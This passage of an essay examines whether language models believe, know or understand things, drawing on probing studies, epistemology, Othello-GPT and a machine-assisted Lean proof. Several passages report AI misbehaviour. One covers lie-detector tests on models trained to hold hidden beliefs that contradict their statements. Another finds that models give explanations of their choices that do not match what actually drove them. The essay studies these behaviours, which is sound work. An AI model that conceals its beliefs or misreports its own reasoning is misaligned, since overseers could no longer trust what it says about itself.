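A probe that had learned nothing would be right half the time. Scoring below that suggests the probes had learned something that produced wrong answers when a statement contained "not". They may have detected whether the words in a sentence belong together, as "earth", "orbits" and "sun" do with or without a negation. The researchers then trained new probes on the plain version of every test statement, along with 550 negated statements about companies, but these probes still scored only 53 to 60% on the negated facts.

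A failed probe doesn't show that the model has no beliefs, since the probe may have tested for the wrong thing or in the wrong place. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained simple linear probes at every layer of a 32-layer Llama model with eight billion parameters. From about layer 4, the probes almost perfectly separated true from false statements like "The city of Paris is in France". Between layers 4 and 10, they misclassified almost all negated statements. By the middle layers, they classified both kinds correctly. The network seems to need several layers to combine "not" with the rest of the sentence, and a probe at an earlier layer seems to detect something that only correlates with truth. This can't fully explain the 2023 failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann took their vectors from the top few layers of a 60-layer model.

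Probes may also just respond to wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this by training a classifier on the words alone. After learning from plain and negated statements about cities, it scored 0.50 on negated statements about what Spanish words mean, the same as guessing. Probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had trained on the internal activity of two Llama 2 models scored 0.96 and 0.99. Those models evidently carry some information about truth that stays the same when the subject changes or a statement includes "not". But in the same comparison, probes trained on statements that one number is larger than another did much worse on statements that one number is smaller, scoring 0.07 for the model with 13 billion parameters and 0.55 for the one with 70 billion.

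Probes also do poorly on sentences whose truth takes some working out. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That score alone is only weak evidence against belief, because a person who reads the sentence without counting has no belief about it either. However, a probe trained directly on lists of five scored 0.82, so the network had computed something about them and stored it in a different form. That counts against uniformity, as does the finding that the direction for truth shifted when the researchers put "Is the following correct?" in front of the statement. They tested models of two to nine billion parameters, and larger ones may be more uniform.

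*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a plausible explanation of why a network trained to predict text would learn to distinguish truth from falsehood. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that can tell whether the preceding text is true will better predict what follows. The researchers trained a very small transformer on artificial text with this property. It first memorised individual facts and only much later began to separate true statements from false ones, at which point its predictions improved.

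A network that predicts unreliable text well has to be good at imitating unreliable speakers, which may make it harder to find out what the model itself believes. A chatbot asked to play a conspiracy theorist will assert falsehoods. A probe should flag them if it tracks the chatbot's own beliefs, but it won't if it tracks the character's. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing such characters and tested eight existing probes. Many failed, especially when they had to separate right answers from wrong ones given by the same character.

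Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. He confirmed the beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. His four detectors worked on ordinary models told to lie, and they worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector that relied on internal activity or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. He concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe.

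There is decent evidence that models have a representation of plain facts about cities that is accurate and works on negated statements. The evidence for a single representation that works across subjects, tasks and characters is poor. Herrmann and Levinstein noted in 2024 that nobody had tests for whether models use such a representation across a wide range of tasks.

### Going by what models do

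In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) think we should attribute beliefs to chatbots as people have attributed them to each other for thousands of years, without looking inside. They start from what they regard as a plain observation, that a chatbot understands and answers questions. They then add assumptions about how mental states are connected, for example that whoever answers a question correctly normally knows the answer, whoever knows something believes it, and whoever acts normally has intentions. They conclude that language models are full cognitive agents, with beliefs, knowledge, desires and plans.

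They know that this looks too quick. Their main defence is that answering questions is a strong sign of knowing, not that it is the same thing as knowing. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, it is reasonable to suspect him even though he might be innocent. In the same way, Ned Block imagined a machine that talks sensibly and has no mind, but being able to imagine such a machine is no reason to think that ChatGPT is one. A sceptic has to name a feature that anything with beliefs must have and show that language models lack it.

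Cappelen and Dever also consider someone they call Adam, who agrees that Claude answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows the answer. They ask how Adam finds out what anybody knows. Teachers give tests because right answers are a sign of knowledge. If Claude doesn't know the answer, its success looks like a fluke, and Adam has no reason to consult it again.

The last point is weak. Researchers can partly explain how a network gets from a name to a stored fact without using the word "know", so Adam can expect further right answers without thinking that Claude knows them. The point about tests is better, but it depends on what else one can expect from the test-taker. A pupil who writes that Madrid is the capital of Spain can almost certainly say which country Madrid is the capital of, so a teacher can learn a lot from one question. For facts that people nearly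 always state in one direction, a language model may answer correctly in that direction but not in the other.

Cappelen and Dever would reply that this is an odd pattern of ability, not a lack of beliefs. They warn against inferring from poor performance that something has no mind. Children, they point out, make things up, give irrelevant answers and cry over what an imaginary friend told them, yet obviously have minds. The warning is fair, but part of their own argument that Claude knows things is that saying so lets us predict what else Claude will get right, and the odder the pattern, the less we can predict this way.

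How much a model's behaviour does hang together is something one can measure. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends superficialism, the view that whether a system believes something depends on stable patterns in what it says and does and not on what it is made of. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, looked for such patterns in four families of models, including GPT-5-mini. They gave each model hundreds of choices between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Neither option was ever better on everything. They then fitted a formula to the choices:

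logit(p) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, and logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Each d is the difference between A and B on one attribute, such as safety, and each β measures how heavily the model weighs that attribute. The formula correctly predicted 80.4% of choices on problems that were not used to fit it. When the researchers replaced an attribute with something irrelevant, like the thickness of the border on the drug's label, the models almost never named the irrelevant attribute as the reason for their choice.

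The models' accounts of their choices were less reliable. The attribute a model named as most important had the most weight in the formula only 61.0% of the time. Some, but not all, of the mismatches were close calls between two attributes. In 314 mismatched cases, the researchers removed one attribute and asked the model to choose again. Removing the attribute with the most weight in the formula changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named.

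Freedman and Toni call this "superficial belief", and they are careful not to claim much for it. The priorities were stable enough to predict choices, but they shifted somewhat with the order of the attributes and between repeated runs. The experiment also tested preferences between invented drugs, so it gives little evidence about whether a model believes that Michelangelo painted a ceiling. It does show that a model's explanation of why it said something can't be relied on, which matters for justification.

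### Justification by track record

Suppose a model does believe that Michelangelo painted the ceiling. On one traditional view, the belief is justified if the believer has good reasons for it. A chatbot can always give reasons when asked. But if the reasons a model gives for choosing a drug are often not what led to its choice, the reasons it gives for naming a painter may not be what led to its answer either.

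Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, doubts that language models meet the classical conditions. He writes that their statements have no clear justification, whether from reasons inside the model or from direct causal links to the facts. He also thinks that believing a claim means committing oneself to it in the face of uncertainty, and he does not see a language model doing that. But he observes that if the facts had been different, what the models say would have been different too. This causal link is indirect. If Raphael had painted the ceiling, people would have written that he did, and models trained on their writing would produce "Raphael".

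Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified when the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer can give reasons. For example, a farmer who can tell at a glance that a cow is ill, and is nearly always right, has a justified belief even if she can't say how she does it. On this view, we can assess whether a belief is justified by counting what share of the beliefs produced by the same process are true.

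Suppose someone asks a chatbot a hundred questions about where, when and how to vote, and it answers 86 correctly. The chatbot is usually right, in the ordinary sense of "usually". But if a neighbour sent one voter in seven to the wrong place or on the wrong day, nobody would say that he *knew* how voting worked in the county. Although reliabilists have never agreed on a minimum accuracy, 86% looks too low for voting rules.

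A chatbot can be very bad at questions about voting rules and close to perfect at questions like who painted the Sistine ceiling, so a figure like that would be little evidence of how it does on the second kind. Voting rules differ from place to place and change between elections, so what people wrote about them a few years ago may be wrong today. The answer to who painted the ceiling has not changed since Michelangelo finished it in 1512, and an enormous number of texts name him.

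This is a version of what philosophers call the generality problem. Every belief comes from many processes at once, depending on how broadly one describes them, and each has its own success rate. To take some more invented numbers, suppose that 90% of the questions a chatbot gets are about well-documented matters, where it is right 98% of the time, and the rest are about obscure ones, where it is right 40% of the time. Its overall reliability is

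0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.922

That makes the chatbot's answers about obscure chapels look far better justified than they are, and its answer about the Sistine Chapel look less justified than it is. Describing the process as narrowly as possible doesn't help. "The process of saying that Michelangelo painted the Sistine ceiling" has a success rate of 100%, but so would any true guess described that way.

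With people, it is hard to choose a description of the process that isn't arbitrary. With language models, researchers may be able to choose a better one, because they can look at how the network produced the answer. Recalling a richly stored fact about a familiar name is one process, and guessing a likely-sounding painter for an unfamiliar chapel is another. Researchers could measure how often each process gives a correct answer. The rate for the process behind the Michelangelo sentence is surely very high, so a reliabilist who grants that the model has a belief should also grant that the belief is justified. She might well deny that the same chatbot's answer about a village church is justified.

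### Right by luck

Even a reliable process can be right by accident. Suppose a county has always had its ballot drop box outside the library. Local websites list that location, and a language model learns it in training. The next year, the county moves the box to the town hall. Just before the next election, builders close the town hall and the county moves the box back. A voter asks the model where the box is, and it answers, without searching the web, that the box is outside the library.

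The answer is true. If the model believes anything, it believes this, and it learned it from good sources by a process that we can suppose is right about drop boxes 95% of the time. But it would have given the same answer if the box had still been at the town hall. The answer is true only because of the builders, and Gettier's Smith was right about the ten coins by the same kind of accident.

If the chatbot had searched first and found the county's new notice, it would have written the same sentence, but it would not have been right by luck. Whether the chatbot knows where the drop box is depends on where this answer came from, so a voter can't tell from the answer itself or from the chatbot's general track record.

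This sort of accident can't happen with the Michelangelo sentence, because who painted the ceiling can't change. It is most likely with facts that do change, because a model's weights stay fixed until someone trains it again.

### Five definitions and a platypus

Justified true belief is only one definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues took five definitions from well-known philosophers, worked out what each would require of a language model, and asked people whether they agreed with the definitions. 105 people responded, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists. They answered on a scale from 1 to 5. In the table, 1 and 2 count as disagreement, and 4 and 5 as agreement.

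| Definition | What a model would need | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (Crispin Sartwell) | Confidence in a truth and in all that follows from it, and in nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief (Robert Nozick) | Confidence in a truth, plus a rationale or a traceable source | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic (Timothy Williamson) | The claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
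| Intellectual virtue (Linda Zagzebski) | A true belief that the model holds only because it aims at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Successful prediction (J.L. Austin) | A belief that leads to other relevant and correct ones | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

To see how much the choice of definition matters, the researchers applied some of them to a small model, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals. On the true-belief definition, this contradiction means that the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. On the definition that requires a justification, it does know, because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals despite their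 eggs. It also knows on the definition that requires successful prediction, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right nearly all the time.

The true-belief definition looks too strict here. Many people would say that mammals don't lay eggs, then remember the platypus and feel no need to give up either belief. Nobody believes everything that follows from what they believe. The survey left out this demanding part of the definition for brevity, so respondents voted on a weaker version. The low score for Williamson's view may not mean much either. He argues that knowledge can't be broken down into belief plus other ingredients, and a "knowledge bank" is a loose test of that.

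Nobody knows how to apply the most popular definition overall, Zagzebski's, to a machine. For Zagzebski, a person knows something when they reach the truth because they were aiming at it in the way an intellectually virtuous person would. Suppose a judge follows every proper procedure but convicts an innocent man on fabricated evidence, and someone then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer. The judge sentences the right man, but the judge's virtue had nothing to do with it. Fierro and colleagues require that a model's belief be "motivated only by truthfulness", and they leave open how anyone could test that. Developers train chatbots partly to please the people who rate their answers, so a strict reading would rule out chatbots, and probably many people too.

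When the researchers asked whether language models know anything now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. The computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. Both groups were more willing to say that language models could know things in theory. Among the philosophers, 24% said they could and 33% said they could not, compared with 55% and 21% among the computer scientists. Few in either group ruled out knowledge in all non-human things, a category that includes animals. The survey had only about fifty philosophers and forty computer scientists, so small differences are not meaningful, though the gap between the groups is large. The respondents answered in 2024 or earlier, with much weaker models in mind.

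### A weaker kind of knowledge

One response is to stop applying definitions of knowledge made for people. Broersen suggests a pragmatic sense of "knowledge", in which we treat a chatbot's answers as its knowledge because otherwise we can't assess it as a partner in conversation. He compares this with saying that a text contains knowledge, which doesn't require the text to believe anything.

L.A. Paul and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim go further and grant language models what they call instrumental knowledge. A model has this knowledge to the extent that it can work out what a task requires and produce suitable outputs, for example by summarising a document or answering a question about geography. They contrast it with worldly knowledge, the more ordinary kind that people have, which rests on structured mental models of things in the world and how they affect one another. The difference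 is one of degree, and a system that gets good enough at its tasks might build up some worldly knowledge, depending on how much the tasks demand and what resources it takes to build that knowledge.

Someone who only walks from the station to the office can memorise a list of turns. To get between any two places in the city, they would need an impossible number of lists, so they would do better to learn how the streets connect. If language models face enough varied questions, they may be under similar pressure to learn how facts connect instead of memorising answers.

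Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, reject the whole project. "The map does not know the way home," they write, and an abacus is not good at arithmetic. The knowledge belongs to the people who make these tools and use them to find their way and calculate. They argue that language models are tools of the same sort, which perform our tasks and have none of their own, and that the models' answers count as true or relevant only by our standards.

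They also deny that predicting text could ever lead to knowledge of causes. Suppose you watch coloured lights on a wall repeatedly go green, yellow, red. You can soon predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside is producing them, or what would make them stop. On their account, children get the idea of a cause by changing things that they want or need to change, and by watching others act. They therefore consider "instrumental knowledge" a bad name, because psychologists already use it for what animals learn about the effects of their own actions.

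The comparison with maps and abacuses is less damaging than it sounds, because neither can do anything by itself, so neither has knowledge on an account based on abilities. A pocket calculator is a harder case for Yildirim and Paul because it can do sums. Unless they require flexibility across many tasks, they will have to say that it has a little instrumental knowledge of arithmetic. They could accept this, but then "knowledge" would mean little more than "competence", and a sceptic could agree that every chatbot has it without becoming less sceptical.

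A thing we use for our own purposes can also know something, though Goddu and colleagues assume it can't. People breed and train sheepdogs to work for farmers, but a sheepdog still knows where the sheep are. So the difference between the dog and a map, which knows nothing, can't just be that the dog is free from human purposes. It may be that the dog can act and see what happens, or that it has needs of its own.

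An AI agent of late 2026 that suspects a line of code of causing a crash can delete the line, run the program again and see whether the crash goes away. The person watching the coloured lights couldn't run such a test. At least for software, this meets the demand for knowledge that comes from making a difference, and it involves much more than guessing the next word. The agent loses much of what it learns this way when the session ends, although developers also train models on the results of such attempts. The 2024 reply of Goddu and colleagues to Yildirim and Paul is now dated on this point.

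Goddu and colleagues' other point is that knowing requires having something at stake, and better tools don't change that. The agent fixes the crash because somebody asked it to, and it doesn't benefit if the program runs. If they are right, even the most capable agent doesn't know anything. But knowing may not require a stake, since a person can know who painted the Sistine ceiling and not care in the least. Goddu and colleagues could answer that the person cares about other things, and learned what it is for something to be true by caring about them. That is a claim about where human knowledge comes from, and they would need a further argument to show that knowledge can't come from anywhere else.

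## What understanding adds to stating facts

A person could memorise a harbour's annual tide table. It contains well over a thousand facts, such as the time of high water on 3 May, and few people would deny that she knows them, since the table is accurate and she has good reason to trust it. But she might not know why high water comes about fifty minutes later each day, or what would happen if the Moon were twice as far away. Someone who understands tides can work out what would happen. The Moon's effect on the tides shrinks with the cube of its distance, so at twice the distance it would be an eighth as strong. The Sun's effect, which is now a little under half of the Moon's, would then be larger, and high water would come at roughly the same time every day.

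Philosophers who write about understanding largely agree that it means grasping connections like these. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) collects several versions of the idea, from Wittgenstein's "seeing connections" to accounts that treat explanatory connections, such as what causes what, as the most important. Someone who grasps these explanatory connections can answer "what if" questions.

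Language models can learn explanations from text, just as they learn facts. People have explained the tides in print many times, so a chatbot that explains them well may only have memorized an explanation. Examiners have the same trouble with students. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, recalls that Alan Turing compared his test for machines to an oral examination, which people use to find out whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". An examiner who suspects parroting asks a question that isn't in the book. But there are well-known arguments that even perfect answers would not show that a machine understands.

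### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. He reads no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he matches the shapes against the rule book and passes other shapes back. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. The argument runs as follows:

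1. The man does everything that a computer running the same program would do.
2. The man does not understand Chinese.
3. If running the program were enough for understanding Chinese, the man would understand it.
4. Therefore, running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The argument does not depend on which program the man runs, so if it works, it works against every chatbot, however well the chatbot answers and whatever researchers find inside it.

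According to the systems reply, it doesn't matter that the man doesn't understand Chinese, because he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes. A single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain doesn't understand Chinese either. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and still not know which character means "rice".

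This answer assumes that only what the man says in English shows what anyone in the situation understands, which Searle's opponents dispute. If someone asks the man in English what he has been discussing, he has no idea, but the same question in Chinese gets an apt answer. Searle's opponents have shown that the man's ignorance is poor evidence that the system doesn't understand Chinese, though they haven't shown that it does.

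The image of a man with a book also makes the process seem much simpler than it is. A language model with eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs roughly sixteen billion arithmetic steps to produce one token. At one step per second, the man would need about five hundred years for each token. Few people have reliable intuitions about a process like that, although its slowness doesn't prove that anything understands.

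Searle would deny that a chatbot grasps how the tides depend on the Moon, because a system can't grasp anything about the Moon by shuffling symbols that mean nothing to it. Whether he is right depends largely on where the meaning of words comes from.

### The octopus on the cable

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment that Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, describe as closely related to Searle's. Two people are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus that knows nothing of life on land taps the cable and gets better and better at predicting what each person will write. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is after her and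 asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, and Bender and Koller think it would have nothing useful to say.

Their argument has these steps:

1. The meaning of words is a relation between the words and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to convey about bears.
2. A system trained only on text has only the words to learn from.
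3. Nobody can work out the relation from the words alone.
4. Therefore, a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean.

The bear example has turned out to be a poor forecast of what machines would be able to write, since any current chatbot will give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller can reply that chatbots were trained on far more text than two islanders' messages, including plenty about bears, and that the right words don't prove that the system attaches any meaning to them.

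Millière and Buckner describe two replies. In the first, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen deny that a speaker has to work out for herself what a name refers to. They build on Saul Kripke's theory that a name refers to a person through a chain of uses going back to the original naming. Someone who has overheard the name "Feynman" and believes only that he was a physicist still refers to Feynman when she uses it. Language models may inherit a name's reference in the same way if they belong to the community that uses it, so "Michelangelo" in a chatbot's answer would refer to Michelangelo.

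Kripke also required each new speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, but a chatbot may have no intentions. The philosopher Steffen Koch replies that developers build language models to continue existing usage, which has the same effect. Jessica Pepp would drop the requirement, because people can pass on a name's reference by repeating the name mechanically.

If this reply succeeds, a chatbot's sentences about the Sistine Chapel really are about the Sistine Chapel. But this kind of reference is easy to achieve, so it contributes little to understanding. Someone who has only overheard Feynman's name can refer to him without understanding anything about his physics.

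Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue instead that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, rather than mainly from a relation to things outside language. There is no object to point to for "justice", and there are no perpetual motion machines, yet both expressions are meaningful. People use concepts when they write, so a model can learn their roles from text. Learning these roles is much closer to what philosophers mean by understanding, because it is about how things connect.

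One problem with this view is that if the whole network of concepts fixes each meaning, changing one belief could change the meaning of every word. Ned Block's version also required links to perception and action. Models trained only on text lacked these links, though current chatbots that take in images and operate software have something like them. A more serious worry is that the links inside a language model may be the wrong kind. A person who has the concept of a bachelor infers that a bachelor is unmarried because being unmarried follows from being a bachelor. A model might produce "unmarried" after "bachelor" only because the two words often occur together.

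Gomes and Shyam add that the texts have a structure that reflects the world, because people have spent centuries recording what they found out about it. Experiments are needed to tell whether a model recovers that structure, and they are easiest in a world small enough to check completely.

### A board the model never saw

Othello is a two-player board game on a grid of 64 squares. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show which colour is now on each square.

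In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves such as "E3, D3, C5", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Beckmann and Queloz report that it still made legal moves almost every time. It did so even in games it can't have memorised, because the researchers had removed every game with the same opening from the training data, a quarter of all possible games.

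Li compares the model to a crow that sits outside a window, listens to two friends calling out their moves in a board game, and eventually starts calling out legal moves itself. On the crow's perch, the friends find two kinds of seed laid out in a grid that matches their board. After they rearrange a few seeds, the crow comes back and calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

The researchers did much the same with the model. They trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, and the best probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. But these probes were small neural networks, and simple linear probes had done badly, so a sceptic could say that the board was in the model's activity only in the sense that a powerful enough decoder could extract it. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes worked almost perfectly when trained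 to label discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". That makes sense for a model that has to predict moves for each player in turn. Both teams also altered the internal board, for example by flipping a disc, and the model switched to moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

So the model has an internal board and uses it, and that board is a world model in the modest sense of a representation that preserves the structure of something and guides behaviour. This is a problem for Bender and Koller's argument, because the model recovered from a string of symbols the situation that the symbols describe. They still have a good answer, which is that the moves in a game of Othello completely determine the board, whereas messages about coconuts don't determine what coconuts are. And nothing in Othello-GPT distinguishes discs on a wooden board from any other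 game with the same structure.

The model's method for updating its board is less impressive. According to Millière and Buckner, later analyses suggest that it uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single compact procedure. This is a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict but together usually give the right result. One rule might cover only what happens to three squares in one row when a disc lands at the end of that row. Nanda's team noticed that the model relied less on its internal board near the end of a game, possibly because shortcuts work well enough when few squares are empty. There is also no evidence that the model plays out possible futures before it picks a move.

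Someone who understands Othello knows one rule for flipping discs that applies to every square and direction. She could use it immediately on a board with ten rows instead of eight, whereas a collection of rules about particular squares would not cover the new rows. Othello-GPT can be said to know where the discs are, but the evidence that it has learned the general rule for flipping them is much weaker.

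### Explaining a rhyme scheme and failing to rhyme

A teacher often checks whether a pupil understands what a haiku is by just asking for a definition. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why this works with people and may not work with language models.

They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that assigns 1 to everything that counts as a correct use of the concept and 0 to everything else. The correct interpretation is f*. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if nobody can answer all of them correctly while misunderstanding the concept. In symbols, for every interpretation f that a human being might have:

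if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

Keystone questions exist because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and whenever they write one. A language model might misunderstand in ways that no person does. A model that answers all the keystone questions correctly but still has the wrong interpretation has what Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding, after the sham villages in the story about Prince Potemkin.

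Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When asked to produce an example of a concept they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time, ranging from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen2-VL. They also failed 40% of the time when asked to edit an example so that it did or did not fit a concept they had defined correctly.

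The models misjudged whether a given example fits in about 27 or 28 cases out of 100. The paper's figure is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme. To measure how common such inconsistency was, the researchers had models produce examples or non-examples of a concept and later judge their own work. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, scored 0.03.

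The study has no control group of people. The researchers give examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make, and the one about rhyme is convincing. But for the psychological biases, the models had to judge posts by Reddit users who wondered whether they were overreacting. Plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would miss it in a stranger's account of a quarrel. So the high rates don't all reflect a kind of misunderstanding that people don't have.

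All of these models are now old, and nobody seems to have published the same test on the models of late 2026. The closest study is *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026), which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The researchers took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping key words. For example, the standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that fixes how a neural network is built and trained, and the false version left out neural networks. The models caught most of the false definitions but also rejected many genuine ones, sometimes for invented reasons. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the models had probably seen the genuine definitions in training. Opus 4.6 was the exception, as it often noticed a problem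 but accepted the definition anyway.

This shows that newer models can still judge definitions unreliably, but it doesn't repeat the potemkin result, because Ejaz and colleagues didn't ask the models to define a term and then use it. Some of the rejections may also be fair, since a committee's official definition can be loose.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Some models are hard to classify as either understanding or not understanding, such as one that tracks a game board accurately using a patchwork of rules, or one that explains rhyme and then fails to rhyme. Beckmann and Queloz propose three levels of understanding, each tied to a kind of mechanism that researchers can look for.

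The lowest level is conceptual understanding, which a model has when it connects the different ways one thing can be presented. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages, in descriptions that didn't name it, and in photographs. When they forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the pattern affects what the model writes, rather than merely occurring when the bridge is mentioned.

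The next level is understanding of the state of the world, which links concepts into facts. A stored fact about where the bridge is counts, and so does Othello-GPT's representation of the board as it changes. It is generous to call storing single facts a kind of understanding, because the woman with the tide table has hundreds of them and doesn't understand the tides.

Beckmann and Queloz's highest level is principled understanding. Their best example is a tiny transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock face with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and failed on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

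The researchers worked out what had changed. The network had come to treat each number as an angle on a circle and to add two numbers by combining their rotations. To choose an answer c to the sum a + b, it gives every candidate a score that is roughly

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over five different values of k. For 55 + 71 and the candidate 13, the term a + b − c is 113, which is a full turn of the circle, so every cosine has its highest value, 1. For a wrong candidate, some of the cosines are lower, and the total falls short. When the researchers disabled the components that carried out this calculation, they could measure how much the network still depended on memorised sums. The general method had formed gradually alongside the memorised sums, and accuracy on new sums jumped only as training removed those.

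The network has replaced thousands of separate facts with one principle, which the woman with the tide table lacked. But Beckmann and Queloz go too far when they conclude that the circuit meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding. An ordinary clock also adds hours by rotation and always gets the right answer, and nobody thinks that it understands arithmetic. Unlike a clock, the network found its method by itself. But someone who understands clock arithmetic can also say what 55 + 71 would be on a clock with 114 hours. The network can handle new sums on a 113-hour clock, but it can't switch to 114 hours because the number 113 is built into its weights.

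Beckmann and Queloz recognise this limit and distinguish such "crystallized" understanding from the "fluid" kind that lets someone find a new principle on the spot. The usual test of the fluid kind is ARC, a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles of this type, each with ten test grids, built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They tested eight reasoning models whose weights are public. The best one, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, with scores ranging from 83% on puzzles about the centre of a grid to 33% on counting.

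Every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model either had a puzzle's rule or lacked it completely, then a model that solved 63.5% of the grids would get all ten right in about 63.5% of the puzzles. If it instead had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would get all ten right in about 1% of the puzzles. The models' results fall between these two figures. Some of the failures will be slips, because one wrong cell makes a whole grid wrong, but the models often seem to have a version of the rule that works for only some grids.

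Mondorf and colleagues found that, inside the models, puzzles clustered by what the solver has to do to the objects, such as recolour or move them, even where the rules were very different, and much less by ideas like being inside something. The models had formed general categories, though not the ones the puzzle designers had in mind. The study didn't include the strongest commercial models, which may well do better.

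### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's model. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, and ran them through Lean's own checker. A second, independently written checker went over everything the theorems depend on. Neither found an error.

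Claude can't have been repeating an existing proof, because there wasn't one. Blind trial and error wouldn't have found one either, even with an enormous number of attempts and a checker to reject the failures. The possible next steps in a proof multiply too fast for that method ever to finish one this long. The checker surely helped, but something had to pick out the promising approaches first, and that takes sensitivity to how one piece of mathematics depends on another.

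Alpöge's announcement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), gives an example of the sort of suggestion that people take as a sign of insight in a colleague. An older proof of a related result counts certain zeros several times over, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge thought of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards the right analogue. To imitate the repeated counting, he and Claude considered linking many copies of a construction called a theta lift into a chain. Claude suggested making the chain √X long, where X is the length of the sum over primes they were studying. Alpöge thought this one line would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". However, he chose the example himself, and he had done much to set up the problem it answered.

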